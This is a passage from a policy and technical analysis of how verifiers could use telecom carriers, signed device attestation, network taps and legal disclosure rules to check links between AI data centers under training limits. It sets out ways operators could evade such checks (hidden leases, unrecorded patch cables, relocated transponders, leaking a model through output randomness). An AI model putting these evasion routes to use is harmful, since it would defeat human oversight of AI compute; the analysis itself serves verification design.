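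| Equipment | What it could sign | Method | What the signature wouldn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router at the end of the link | Its startup software and settings | RFC 9683, with a security chip | Software inside another vendor's module |
| Coherent plug-in module | Its identity | CMIS commands, if the module has them | Data rate and errors |
| Separate transponder | Data rate, name received from the far end, errors | RFC 9683 for the software, plus a signed token for the readings | Which building each end is in |
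| Optical switch | Which channel goes in which direction | The same | Where the fiber leads |
| Amplifier | Strength of the light | The same | Data rate, since it decodes nothing |

The "signed token" in the table could be an Entity Attestation Token, a separate IETF format that Fedorkow and colleagues mention for claims their own procedure doesn't cover. A TPM can't sign a data rate as part of a quote unless the device has first measured the setting into a register. Each transponder, optical switch and amplifier would also need a security chip. RFC 9683 covers routers, switches and firewalls, so a verifier would have to ask whether each model of optical equipment has one.

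### One signed reading

Suppose a carrier sells an 800-gigabit wavelength between two data centers 300 km apart, using its own transponders, which can sign tokens. The verifier sends a random number to the transponder at the first site, which replies with a quote and a token. The token contains the random number, the transponder's serial number, a line rate of 800 gigabits per second, the port name received from the far end, and the number of data blocks that error correction failed to repair in the last 15 minutes, which is zero.

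If the signatures on a device's reading are valid, the verifier knows that a particular manufacturer built the device, that it started with genuine software, and that it produced the reading after the verifier asked. At 800 gigabits per second, about 720 trillion bits arrive in 15 minutes. A receiver can't decode them all without an uncorrected error unless the path supports that rate, so a signed reading of no uncorrected errors over those 15 minutes is strong evidence of the lit capacity of that one channel. It doesn't show how much data the customer sent.

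The evidence about the far end is much weaker, because the carrier chose the port name. The verifier could test the connection using the 32 spare bytes of the G.709 trail identifier. It would give the first transponder a random number to send in those bytes, and ask the second to sign the number it receives. A match would show that data from the first device had reached the second, whatever names the carrier had entered. Existing transponders would probably need new software for this.

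Even then, the second certificate contains a serial number but no address. If someone moved that transponder to an undeclared data center 60 km further along the route, its signatures would remain valid. The round trip would take about 600 microseconds longer, which the verifier would notice if it had a measurement from before the move.

A technician could also give a transponder a false input by connecting its output to its own input through a coil of fiber and setting the expected name to match. The transponder would then correctly report an 800-gigabit signal, even though the fiber leads back to the same device. The random-number test would catch this, because nothing would reach the second transponder.

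An unrecorded patch cable is harder to catch. The short cable from the far transponder could lead to the declared cluster, or to another transponder that sends the data on to a third site. The signed reading and the result of the random-number test would be the same in both cases.

The carrier could also leave devices out. If it has twelve transponders serving the two sites and gives the verifier access to eight, all eight will pass. The manufacturer might help, since it issued a certificate for every device it shipped. With a list of the serial numbers sold to the carrier, a verifier could ask where each device is. A large carrier would have thousands to account for, including spares and units it had resold, but it would at least have to explain any that were missing.

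### The attempt to attest a whole path

Some network engineers have tried to extend attestation from single devices to entire routes. In *NASR*, Cam-Winget and Iannone (2025) asked the IETF to form a working group on Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding, arguing that customers have almost no way to audit the devices that carry their traffic. In one of their examples, the shortest network path between Sion and Geneva runs through France, which Swiss banking rules would not allow, so a bank would want proof that its data had taken the longer path inside Switzerland.

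*Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding (NASR) Architecture* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a customer could get signed evidence about the path its traffic takes. The customer sends the network operator its requirements for the path. The operator's controller chooses suitable devices and sends an empty evidence form along the route, and each device adds its own signed evidence. An appraiser checks the completed form, and the customer receives the result. While the service runs, each device also produces a proof of transit to show that traffic is still passing through it. If the route crosses several operators, the first one passes the request to the others.

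The proposal failed at a meeting in March 2025. According to the minutes published by the IETF (2025), attendees agreed by 84 to 11 that the IETF was the right place for the problem, but split 47 to 52 on whether it was tractable. The proposed charter had 34 supporters and 57 opponents, and 14 attendees expressed no opinion. The responsible area director advised the proponents to first do as much as possible in the IETF's existing attestation group, and to clarify what the method could prove and who would implement it.

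During the discussion, someone asked whether NASR would have to attest everything along a path. The answer was that it covers only whether traffic passes through a node, and "Cannot prove that it does not go through other nodes." A device could copy the traffic to a third place, sign nothing, and leave no gap in the evidence. Path attestation could therefore help show that two AI sites are connected, but not that they are separate. The operator's controller also chooses which devices to ask, so a verifier who doubts a carrier's honesty still sees only the devices that the carrier selects.

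The IETF's *Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding (nasr)* effort ended in May 2025, according to its history page, which lists no later entries. The architecture draft expired that September.

*Trusted Path Routing* (Birkholz, Voit and colleagues, 2025), a related draft that expired in January 2026, has neighboring routers exchange signed evidence whenever they authenticate the link between them, for example through MACsec. A router then sends sensitive traffic only over links to neighbors whose evidence passes the check. On a long-haul link, each router would hold fresh signed evidence of which router was at the other end, which would be useful to a verifier.

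The trusted-path draft exempts "transparently-transited" devices, which can't read the packets passing through them. On an encrypted long-haul link, that covers every transponder, amplifier and optical switch the carrier owns, so only the AI company's own routers would be left to sign anything. Software that changes after startup is also a problem for the trusted-path approach, and *Extending Trusted Path Routed* (Krontiris, Giannetsos and Birkholz, 2025) sets out the open issues in adding run-time monitoring.

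### A verifier's own device at the uplink

A verifier could avoid many of these problems by installing its own equipment in a place it has inspected. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, April 2026) examines devices that copy network traffic without disrupting it. Taps on the fibers that leave a data center could capture all traffic in and out, provided the building has no other connection to the outside.

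*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes such a device in detail. The device sits between the AI cluster and the outside world, usually at a point where the operator has already decrypted the traffic. It overwrites the parts of each packet in which the operator could hide a message, releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either, and hashes the contents. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes and asks the operator to produce the matching data for checks in a separate secure facility. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching it.

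Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither controls the result. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, let the operator see every bit that goes to the verifier and let the verifier check that the device is using the agreed numbers. This design avoids a limitation of RFC 9683, its dependence on a manufacturer. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip manufacturing which concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

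Cankaya and colleagues write that the design still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation ran at only about 39 megabits per second, though others have built packet-scrubbing hardware for 100-gigabit links. An operator could still hide data in the random variation of a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 processors answering users at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days.

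They designed the gateway for a cluster that answers users' requests and sends out little data. Cankaya estimates that taps on such traffic would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price. For the much heavier traffic inside a data center, he estimates 0.2 to 1.5% and expects the taps could only sample it. A link that joins two sites for training crosses the edge of the building, like users' requests, but carries gradients, like the network inside, so the lower estimate doesn't apply. At 16 petabits per second, the low end of Meta's examples, a verifier would have to tap 20,000 channels of 800 gigabits per second.

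Storage is another obstacle, because the operator has to keep whatever the device hashes in order to answer challenges. In the DeepSeek-R1 example, each site sends about 1.1 terabits per second, or roughly 12 petabytes a day. Cankaya would let the operator keep only enough information to reconstruct the data on request, but reconstructing gradients would require repeating part of the training run and getting exactly the same numbers.

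A carrier could host a simpler version. On a wavelength service, it already has a rack with power in or near the building, and the customer's signal arrives there as ordinary short-reach Ethernet. A splitter at that point could feed a verifier's device, if the link can still work with some of its light diverted. The device could count packets even if the operator encrypts traffic with MACsec. Those counts may be enough for a verifier who only wants to know whether two sites exchange enough data to train a model together. The device would also replace the operator-run monitoring software that Sarbakysh and Moskvin used.

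On dark fiber, the carrier may have only a passive panel in the building, so it would have to add a shelf and a power supply. The light at the panel is also much harder to read because it consists of dozens of coherent channels. The IETF's draft on plug-in modules notes that vendors' proprietary formats are often necessary for the best performance, so the verifier would need a compatible receiver for every channel. If the transponder is a plug-in module inside the AI company's router, as in Meta's newer design, there is no short-reach signal between the two to tap. The device would have to go on the cables that connect the router to the rest of the building, which the carrier can't access.

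A device at the carrier's panel covers only the fibers that run through that panel. Cankaya requires that no traffic can bypass the taps, which means physically monitoring the whole building. If two carriers serve a data center and the operator also has its own cable, the verifier needs a device on each of the three, and an inspector has to check around the building for any other cables.

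## Whether carriers would be independent and reliable witnesses

A verifier needs the carrier's permission to install its own device on the carrier's panel. Most other evidence about a link also comes through the carrier, so its reliability depends on the carrier's honesty and record-keeping.

A verifier would have sensible reasons to trust a carrier. The carrier doesn't run the data centers at either end, so if an AI company breaks a limit on training, the violation is the customer's. The carrier also wrote its records before any verifier asked for them, because accountants need them to bill customers and repair crews need them to find the right strand when a cable is cut. A carrier that wanted to hide a lease would have to falsify contracts, invoices and splice records while keeping the true splice records for the next repair, and many employees would know. Large carriers also sell to competing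 AI companies, and a company that respected a limit would be angry to learn that its carrier had helped a rival evade it.

But a reputation for discretion is valuable too, because AI companies often don't want rivals to know where they are building and may prefer a carrier that says little. When Zayo announced its 8,000-mile construction program in April 2026, it described the main customer only as "a leading global AI infrastructure partner" and didn't name NVIDIA until August.

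### How much carriers depend on AI customers

Zayo's program consists of about 3,000 route miles on six new long-haul routes, such as Denver to Chicago and Atlanta to Ashburn, and more than 5,000 miles of added cable along ten existing corridors, according to Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*. *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* (Casper, 2026) reports that NVIDIA is a customer, not a part-owner. NVIDIA gets "significant access" to capacity on all these routes, while Zayo owns and operates them and sells the rest to others. Zayo's spokesperson gave no price.

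The program's route miles equal less than 4% of the 224,000 that Zayo already has, but Zayo says the program includes more than 15 million fiber miles (a fiber mile is one strand, one mile long), compared with 32 million in its existing network.

Swan, in *AI Changing the Commercial Model for Fiber Build*, writes that carriers used to build new routes first and look for customers afterwards. In this case NVIDIA committed first, which helped to justify Zayo's investment. Zayo might therefore find it harder to offend NVIDIA than a customer that arrived after the route was built.

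NVIDIA mainly sells chips, so it may not be the company a verifier wants to inspect. But if it passed some of its capacity on to companies that buy those chips, Zayo's order would still name NVIDIA, as it would any other reseller.

Lumen has signed far larger contracts. Lumen (2026) puts the total value of its agreements for Private Connectivity Fabric, its brand for custom fiber networks, at over $13.5 billion. That is more than a year of the company's revenue at the latest quarter's rate of $2.715 billion. Most of the buyers have been hyperscalers, according to Fierce Network's *Lumen says neoclouds now fuel its enterprise growth*.

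Contract totals exaggerate Lumen's dependence on hyperscalers because the money arrives over a long period. When the agreements came to about $10 billion, Lumen expected them to produce $400 to 500 million of recurring revenue by the end of 2028. If that is a yearly figure, it equals roughly 4% of current revenue. The hyperscalers' full share of Lumen's business may be larger, since they may buy other services. Still, Lumen has a strong reason to keep these customers happy, because it lost $265 million in the quarter and its chief executive credits demand from AI for momentum in the part of the business that is growing.

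Verizon depends much less on any one of them. It has leased several dark fiber routes to Google for what its chief executive called "well in excess of a billion dollars", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Inks $1 Billion Fiber Deal with Google* (2026). Verizon's quarterly revenue was $34.3 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Verizon Strikes Fiber Deal With Google Worth Over $1B*, so even if Google paid a full billion in one year, that would be less than 1% of Verizon's annual revenue. An analyst quoted in Fierce Network's *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers* (2026) called the deal "still small in the grand scheme", though Verizon expects to announce others worth several billion dollars by the end of the year. Verizon could therefore probably risk displeasing Google, though it would have less to tell a verifier about dark fiber.

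Long contracts also protect a carrier to some extent. A customer that has bought a 20-year right of use can't easily cancel it just because the carrier answered a regulator's question. But the customer can still take its next order elsewhere, which matters more to a carrier that is counting on growth.

A carrier might keep quiet about a link to please a customer, but it has no obvious reason to invent one. The verifier can therefore believe a carrier that admits a link exists, even if the link serves its largest customer, but a denial deserves much more doubt.

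### Owners with money in AI companies

A carrier's owners could put pressure on it, as its customers could. According to the FCC's notice *Streamlined International Applications Accepted For Filing* (June 2026), two investment firms, DigitalBridge of the United States and EQT of Sweden, each hold 45% of the votes in Zayo. Each nominates four of the 13 board members, and they choose three more together. The notice describes each firm's position as "negative control", which means that it can block decisions but can't impose them.

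SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, completed its purchase of DigitalBridge on 30 September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *SoftBank completes USD 3.1 bn acquisition of DigitalBridge* (2026). Under the structure in the FCC's notice, SoftBank takes over DigitalBridge's 45% of Zayo's votes but holds none of the equity, because the money in Zayo belongs to the investors in DigitalBridge's funds.

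However, CNA's *SoftBank completes final phase of $30 billion investment in OpenAI* reports that SoftBank has invested a total of $64.6 billion in OpenAI and owns 13% of the company. NVIDIA was also a lead investor in OpenAI's latest funding round. If a verifier asked Zayo about a link between two OpenAI sites, one of Zayo's two controlling investors and the main customer for its new routes would both own part of OpenAI.

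Baldock (2026), in *SoftBank completes $3.1bn purchase of DigitalBridge*, reports that DigitalBridge will operate independently under its existing chief executive, Marc Ganzi. But Ganzi has also said that Son aims to control three layers of AI, according to 凤凰网's *英媒：孙正义AI雄心超出软银承受能力，拿什么控制“三层蛋糕”？* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the Financial Times. The layers are language models through OpenAI, chips through the designer Arm, and power and data centers through DigitalBridge.

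A board member seems unlikely to ask engineers to falsify a splice record, and EQT would have strong reason to object. A board is more likely to influence whether the carrier becomes a witness at all. If Zayo needed its board's approval to sign an agreement with a verifier, SoftBank might be able to block the agreement without anyone lying. A verifier should therefore find out who votes at a carrier before drawing conclusions from the carrier's refusal.

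### Errors and intruders

An honest carrier can still give wrong information if its records are inaccurate. There seems to be no published measurement of how often carriers' fiber records contain errors, but US regulators have checked a similar kind of record. In the late 1990s, FCC auditors compared the regional Bell telephone companies' property records with the equipment in their switching buildings, and estimated that the companies could not account for about $5 billion worth of equipment. The companies disputed the auditors' methods. That equipment was in staffed buildings, whereas most long-haul fiber is underground, where it is probably harder to check.

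Leased long-haul fiber is easier to track than old telephone equipment because each lease is worth a lot of money and a customer that has paid for 24 strands will complain if it gets 22. But errors that cost nobody money can last for years, such as a canceled lease whose strands still connect two buildings. This matters to a verifier because an operator could light those strands without placing a new order.

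Intruders are another source of error. Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that the U.S. government links to China. In November 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several American telecom companies. They had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. By the end of the year, a White House official said nine American carriers had been affected. In August 2025, the United States and allied governments warned that the hackers targeted large backbone routers and the routers where carriers connect to customers, and often changed their settings to keep access for a long time.

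These findings concern routers, call records and wiretap data, and don't show that anyone reached the optical equipment or fiber inventories that a verifier would ask about. But if a carrier can fail to notice a foreign intelligence service on its routers, it can't be certain that a figure from its network is accurate. Signed evidence from the routers would catch only some of these intrusions.

The intruder might also belong to the government under inspection. If China and the United States agreed to limit training, and an American verifier relied on readings from a carrier in a third country that served Chinese sites, China would have a motive to alter those readings. The carrier could then unknowingly pass on false figures. A paper contract or the number of strands in a splice box would be harder to alter.

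Serving as a witness would also make a carrier a more attractive target for spies and saboteurs, because a verifier would want it to compile a list of which AI sites connect to each other, how much capacity joins them and where the fiber runs. Most carriers have no reason to keep such a list in one place today. A careful carrier might therefore answer questions about one pair of sites at a time and keep no combined list.

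### The capacity swaps of 2001

Carriers have given outsiders misleading accounts of their capacity sales before. Around 2000, they had built far more long-distance fiber than they could sell, while investors still expected fast growth. Some began to trade capacity with one another. Suppose two carriers each sell the other a 20-year right to use a route for $100 million. The payments cancel out, but each carrier could record the $100 million it received as revenue at once and spread the cost of its purchase over 20 years, at $5 million a year. Both carriers would then appear to have grown, even though neither had gained any money from the trade.

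Global Crossing and Qwest did this with several companies, including each other. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American companies tell investors, accused Qwest of fraudulently recording more than $3.8 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2002, some of it from swaps. Qwest paid $250 million to settle, without admitting or denying the charges. In a milder case in 2005, the SEC found that Global Crossing had not properly told investors how much its results relied on these swaps, and three of its executives paid $100,000 each.

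The lies were mostly about money, and the fiber itself existed. But the SEC alleged that Qwest had secretly promised some buyers that they could later exchange the route they had bought for a different one. Anyone who read only the main contract would not have known that the customer could end up with another route. A verifier should therefore ask a carrier to certify that it has shown every side agreement as well as the lease.

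Asking the other party to a swap wouldn't have helped, because both sides gained from it and would have given the same account. Outside auditors were no safeguard either, and the same firm, Arthur Andersen, audited both Qwest and Global Crossing.

Lumen later absorbed both companies through a series of mergers. The people involved left long ago, so the swaps are no reason to distrust Lumen in particular. But they weaken the argument that a carrier would never risk its reputation, because executives at large, well-known carriers did so for several years, even though securities laws already punished such conduct.

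### A carrier and its own government

If the verifier is a foreign state, the carrier's independence from its customer matters less than its independence from its own government.

China's three main carriers, China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile, are state-owned, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organizations to support the state's intelligence work. The FCC revoked China Telecom's permission to operate in the United States in 2021 after concluding that the Chinese government could exploit, influence and control the company. An American verifier could hardly accept China Telecom's word about fiber between two Chinese data centers.

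American carriers are private companies and can challenge official demands in court, but some have also secretly cooperated with the government. In 2006, Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, disclosed that optical splitters in San Francisco copied internet traffic from the company's fiber into a room associated with the National Security Agency. In 2008, Congress gave legal immunity to carriers that had helped with such programs. Qwest, however, had refused the agency's request for customers' call records, according to a lawyer for its former chief executive.

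Zayo also has a recent letter of agreement with a U.S. agency concerning national security or law enforcement, according to the FCC's notice on the carrier. SoftBank has agreed to take on the obligations that apply to Zayo's indirect owners. Such letters often deal with foreign access to American networks, but the notice doesn't describe the terms of this one, so a Chinese official couldn't rule out that the U.S. government could tell Zayo what to say.

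A carrier's report to a foreign state is best treated as a declaration by the inspected side. The carrier is legally separate from the AI company, but both answer to the same government, which may be the one hiding something. Until a foreign inspector checks the report, it adds little to the government's own word. It is still useful as a starting point for inspection. In nuclear inspections, states report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and its inspectors then check the reports. Similarly, if a carrier stated that two fiber pairs join two buildings, a foreign inspector would have a specific claim to check.

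By contrast, a government that wants to enforce a limit on its own AI companies can use its power over domestic carriers to get honest answers when its regulator questions them.

### When a second witness helps

A verifier can respond to all this by asking more than one party, but a second answer adds less if both witnesses would fail for the same reason.

Suppose that operators have declared 1,000 pairs of sites to be unconnected, but 100 of these pairs have a hidden lease. The verifier asks the carrier about each pair. The carrier correctly reports no lease for the 900 pairs that have none, but through error or dishonesty it also reports no lease for 20 of the 100 that do. It therefore answers "no lease" 920 times, and 20 of those answers are false. A denial lowers the chance of a hidden lease from 10% to about 2.2%.

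Suppose the verifier asks both the carriers and the companies that run the buildings where the fiber would end, and each group misses one hidden lease in five.

- If their mistakes have nothing to do with the carrier's, they catch 16 of the 20 that the carrier missed. Only 4 false denials remain among 904, or about 0.4%.
- If they simply copied their records from the carrier's, they miss the same 20. The chance stays at 2.2%, and the second answer was worthless.
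- Suppose instead that an investor with influence over both companies persuades them to keep quiet about 10 of the 100 leases, and that they miss the others independently. Each still misses 20 in total, but they now miss about 11 together, which leaves a chance of about 1.2%.

In the shared-investor case, extra witnesses barely help, and two independent witnesses do better than a dozen with the same investor. If the verifier added ten more companies under the same influence, they would all stay silent about the same 10 leases, and the chance would never fall below 1.1%.

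The numbers are invented, but two companies' records can be wrong for the same reason. Building staff may copy a customer's name from the carrier's letter of authorization, so a mistake in the letter ends up in both companies' records. DigitalBridge's funds hold large stakes in Zayo and in Switch, the data center company that ordered Midco's 500 circuits. On a Zayo link into a Switch building, clerical errors would be largely independent because the two companies have separate staff and databases, but pressure from their shared investor might affect both.

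| Witnesses | What could make both wrong by accident | What could make both lie |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier and building operator | One copied its record from the other | An investor or customer they share, or their government |
| Carriers at the two ends of a cross-border link | Both use the route map drawn when the cable went in | Little, if their governments are rivals |
| Carrier and equipment maker | The maker knows what it sold, but relies on the carrier for where it is | A large customer or investor they share |
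| Carrier and inspector | The inspector looks only where the carrier's map points | Little, if the inspector chooses the place and time |

Statements from the carriers at both ends of a link work best when the link crosses a border, because neither government controls both carriers. But links for joint training often stay within one country. All six of Zayo's new routes, for example, are inside the United States.

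Equipment makers can add evidence that a carrier doesn't control. IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen deploys 400G on a routed optical network* lists Ciena as Lumen's supplier for long-haul optical transport, so Ciena's sales records would show roughly how many transponders Lumen had to account for. On dark fiber, the makers that sell directly to AI companies would be even more useful. But some of the same investors are investing in equipment makers too. In March 2026, NVIDIA announced investments of $2 billion each in Coherent and Lumentum, two makers of lasers and optical parts, according to Data Center Frontier. If a verifier asked Zayo and Coherent about NVIDIA's own links, it would be asking NVIDIA's fiber supplier and a company that NVIDIA partly owns.

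Random physical checks are the strongest of these remedies, especially on long routes. Zayo's 622-mile dark fiber route from Umatilla, Oregon, to Reno, Nevada, has 13 amplifier sites, all owned by Zayo. To conceal a lit fiber pair on this route, an operator would have to disguise its amplifiers at nearly every site, because it wouldn't know which one an inspector would choose. The inspector would still need Zayo to unlock the hut and explain which racks belong to whom, but labels and power cables would give some idea of whether this was true.

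An inspector who visits leases drawn at random from a carrier's list can find false descriptions, but not leases the carrier left off. If a carrier reports 40 leases and describes one falsely, ten random visits have a 25% chance of including it. If four descriptions are false, the chance of finding at least one rises to 70%. To find omitted leases, the verifier has to choose huts and buildings at random, count the cables there, and check whether the carrier's records explain them all.

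Legal penalties would add to the effect of these visits. If a carrier cared only about money and had a 25% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be more than three times its gain from lying to deter it. At a 70% chance, a penalty of a little under half the gain would be enough. More inspections would therefore allow smaller fines, which a government might find easier to impose on a carrier whose network it depends on.

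## What carriers may lawfully disclose, and who answers for a wrong statement

Fines and inspections can make a carrier's answer more truthful only if the law lets the carrier answer. In the United States, a carrier that voluntarily gave a regulator the details of a customer's link could break federal law, and it could also owe the customer damages for breach of contract.

### The American privacy rule for network records

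The main obstacle to disclosure is section 222 of the Communications Act (*Privacy of customer information* in the U.S. Code). It covers information about the "quantity, technical configuration, type, destination, location, and amount of use" of a telecommunications service that the carrier has only because of its relationship with the customer. A verifier's questions about capacity, endpoints and traffic fall almost entirely within that definition. The carrier may use this information to provide the service, send bills and prevent fraud, but it may not disclose details that identify the customer unless the law requires it or the customer approves.

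If a customer asks in writing, the carrier *must* disclose the information to anyone the customer names. A regulator could therefore require every AI company to sign such a request for all its links as a condition of a permit, and the carriers would have to comply. A company that refused to sign would at least draw attention to itself. The rule doesn't limit whom the customer can name, so an auditor or a foreign inspector would seem to qualify, although other laws might stop a carrier from sending network details abroad.

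Resale weakens this route. If a reseller ordered the link, the reseller is the carrier's customer, and a request signed by the AI company doesn't bind the carrier. The regulator would need a signature from each company in the chain.

Section 222 also protects proprietary information that carriers share with each other. A carrier that receives such information in order to provide a service may use it only for that purpose, and this part of the section has no exception for customer approval. If three carriers share a route, each could describe its own segment, but the carrier that coordinated the route would risk breaking the law if it described the other two segments.

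A carrier may disclose combined figures once it has removed customers' identities and characteristics. For example, it could report that it leases 300 fiber pairs between two states. But if only one customer leases fiber between two buildings, the total for those buildings describes that customer.

Carriers have reason to be careful about what they disclose. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) reports that the FCC penalized AT&T roughly $57 million and Verizon roughly $47 million for mishandling customers' location data. A fiber route reveals less about a person than a phone's location does, but the FCC relied on the same privacy rules in those cases.

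### Whether the rule covers dark fiber

Section 222 applies to a "telecommunications service", which the Communications Act defines as transmission that a company offers to the public for a fee. A company that leases out unlit strands, known as dark fiber, transmits nothing. It also often negotiates each lease separately, which suggests a private contract rather than a public offer. In 1994, a federal appeals court in Washington sent back an FCC decision that had treated dark fiber as a common-carrier service. Several telephone companies had supplied it under individual contracts, and the court found that the FCC hadn't shown that they offered it to the public in general.

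Section 222 therefore probably does not cover dark fiber leases to AI companies, and it may not cover a managed network that a carrier builds for one customer. It most clearly covers wavelength services that a carrier sells on standard terms to anyone who orders them.

This removes the federal ban on disclosure for dark fiber, but it also removes the carrier's duty to answer when the customer asks it to. The carrier could decline even if an AI company consented to full disclosure, perhaps because its lawyers saw no benefit in replying. A regulator would then need another legal power to compel an answer. Communications law already lets the FCC require carriers to file their contracts, but there is the same uncertainty about whether that power covers companies that lease out fiber privately.

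### Giving records to a government

A second law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, bars a company that provides a communication service to the public from knowingly giving a government agency records about a customer, unless the customer consents or one of a few exceptions applies. Like section 222, it might not cover dark fiber, because a company that leases out strands might not be providing a communication service to the public.

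Where the act applies, what the agency can get depends on the kind of order. With a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, it can obtain basic facts such as the customer's name and address, the type of service, the start date and how the customer pays. For a carrier's wavelength service, this could be enough to establish that a link exists. For most other records, such as the route and the number of channels, the agency needs a court order, and the judge must find specific facts suggesting that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation. A regulator could not meet that test for routine quarterly reports from every carrier, so it would need customers' consent or a new statute.

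The act defines a government agency as a federal, state or local one, so it stops a carrier from volunteering records to the Commerce Department but not from giving the same records to a private auditor or even a foreign government. An auditor could be a useful intermediary, but if the government directed the auditor's work, a court might treat the auditor as part of the government.

### Contracts and European law

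Even if both statutes permit a disclosure, the carrier's contract may forbid it. Leases for long-haul fiber usually include a confidentiality clause that covers the price, the route and often the existence of the deal. These clauses normally allow disclosures required by law, but many oblige the carrier to warn the customer first so that the customer can object in court. A carrier would therefore breach its contract by answering a voluntary request but not a compulsory one. Even then, the warning could give the data center operator weeks to switch off channels or move equipment. A treaty alone might not count as "required by law" until the carrier's own country had passed a statute implementing it.

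In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation protects people, not companies, so it would cover little in a fiber lease beyond the names of the staff who signed it. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 is more relevant because it requires member states to keep communications on public networks confidential, along with the related "traffic data", which can include a communication's volume and route. A carrier's packet counts on a wavelength service would probably fall under this rule, while the number of strands in a lease probably would not. Member states may pass exceptions for national security or criminal investigations, so the rules can differ between the two ends of a link that crosses a border.

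European telecom regulators can demand information from network operators, but only for their own tasks, which don't include AI oversight. The EU's Gigabit Infrastructure Act of 2024 also makes operators supply the location and route of their ducts and poles so that others can reuse them, but not of the cables inside, including dark fiber. A verifier could use this information to find out where a link might run, but not who has leased strands there.

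### The objection to handing over fiber maps

Some officials object to any central record of fiber routes because it would help anyone trying to cut off a region. In 2003, Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, used public sources to map American fiber networks and the businesses that depended on them. Officials and executives who saw the work worried about its publication, and a former White House adviser on cybersecurity suggested he burn it after getting his grade. A list of links between AI data centers would be even more sensitive.

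Governments already collect records of this kind, which weakens the objection somewhat. In its 2025 order *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures*, the FCC asks applicants for the coordinates or street address of each landing station, the full route on the seabed, and the places where the terminal equipment connects to networks on land. The FCC evidently judged that the benefit to national security was worth the risk of holding this information.

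However, outsiders have broken into such collections before. *Communications Privacy*, from the American privacy group EPIC, lists the systems that give police court-ordered access among those breached in the Salt Typhoon intrusions. Intruders who break into a system that carriers build for officials can search it too.

The FCC's order abolished the joint capacity report that co-owners of a cable used to file, which had required them to share commercially sensitive figures with one another. Each company now reports only its own capacity to the FCC, which adds up the figures. A verifier of land links could go further and leave the detailed maps with the carriers. For each link, it would keep only the two addresses, the number of strands and a hash of the underlying records, so that it could detect any later change to them.

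American law also protects information about critical infrastructure that companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security. Journalists and rivals can't obtain it through public-records requests. But if the company submitted it in good faith, the government can't use it directly in a civil lawsuit, so it would be a poor basis for enforcing limits on AI training.

### A certificate that is wrong by 30 terabits

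Suppose a carrier sells 100 wavelengths of 400 gigabits per second each between two data centers, or 40 Tb/s in total, but certifies only 25 of them, or 10 Tb/s. Suppose also that a rule requires the regulator to inspect any two sites with more than 20 Tb/s between them. The regulator relies on the certificate and doesn't inspect. A year later, it discovers that the operator has used the link to train a model above the legal limit, and it spends $3 million investigating.

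The carrier's legal position depends on why the figure was wrong.

- *Honest error.* The carrier had bought a smaller company, and an old typing mistake in that company's records placed 75 circuits in a different building. Staff compared the orders with the invoices, as they should have, but the invoices repeated the mistake.
- *Carelessness.* An employee searched the records for the operator's name and missed 75 circuits that a reseller had ordered for the same address.
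- *Lie.* An executive knew about all 100 circuits and left out 75 because the customer asked.

If the regulator was the FCC, its general rule on truthful statements would apply. A company breaks that rule if it gives the agency a materially wrong fact in writing without a reasonable basis for believing it. The carrier in the first case probably had a reasonable basis, and the one in the second probably didn't. In the third case, the executive could also face prosecution, because knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

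Compensation is a different matter from punishment, and here the law offers very little.

| Who might claim | Honest error | Carelessness | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, as a penalty | Usually a corrected report | A fine | A fine, loss of a license, prosecution of the person who signed |
| Regulator, for its $3 million | Nothing | Probably nothing | Perhaps, through a fraud claim |
| A rival AI company that kept to the limit | Nothing | Only if the carrier meant it to rely on the certificate | Possibly, if it relied on the certificate and the carrier expected that |
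| People whom the model harms | Nothing | Very unlikely | Unlikely, since the harm is so indirect |

The regulator has no contract with the carrier, so it can't sue for breach. American courts also usually don't let a government recover the cost of ordinary public work, such as an investigation, unless a statute allows it.

A rival could argue that the carrier was careless in the information it gave out. Under the rule that many American courts follow, a supplier of wrong information is liable only to the limited group it meant to guide, and only for financial losses caused by relying on the information. If the law requires the supplier to provide the information, liability extends to anyone the requirement was meant to protect, for the kinds of transaction it was meant to cover. A statute requiring carriers to report could therefore accidentally create thousands of possible claimants if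 Congress didn't specify whom it was meant to protect.

If the carrier instead certifies 40 Tb/s when the true figure is 10, the regulator inspects and perhaps orders the operator to stop a training run, and the operator loses money. The operator does have a contract with the carrier, but these contracts usually limit damages to a credit or a few months' fees and exclude lost profits. A court may set such a limit aside for fraud and, in some states, for gross negligence. The carrier might also lose a customer, and some carriers depend heavily on a few customers.

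Under private law, a carrier is liable mainly for figures that are too high, because most people harmed by a figure that is too low can't sue. A careful lawyer who saw two defensible figures would therefore advise the carrier to certify the lower one, and only a public penalty can correct this incentive.

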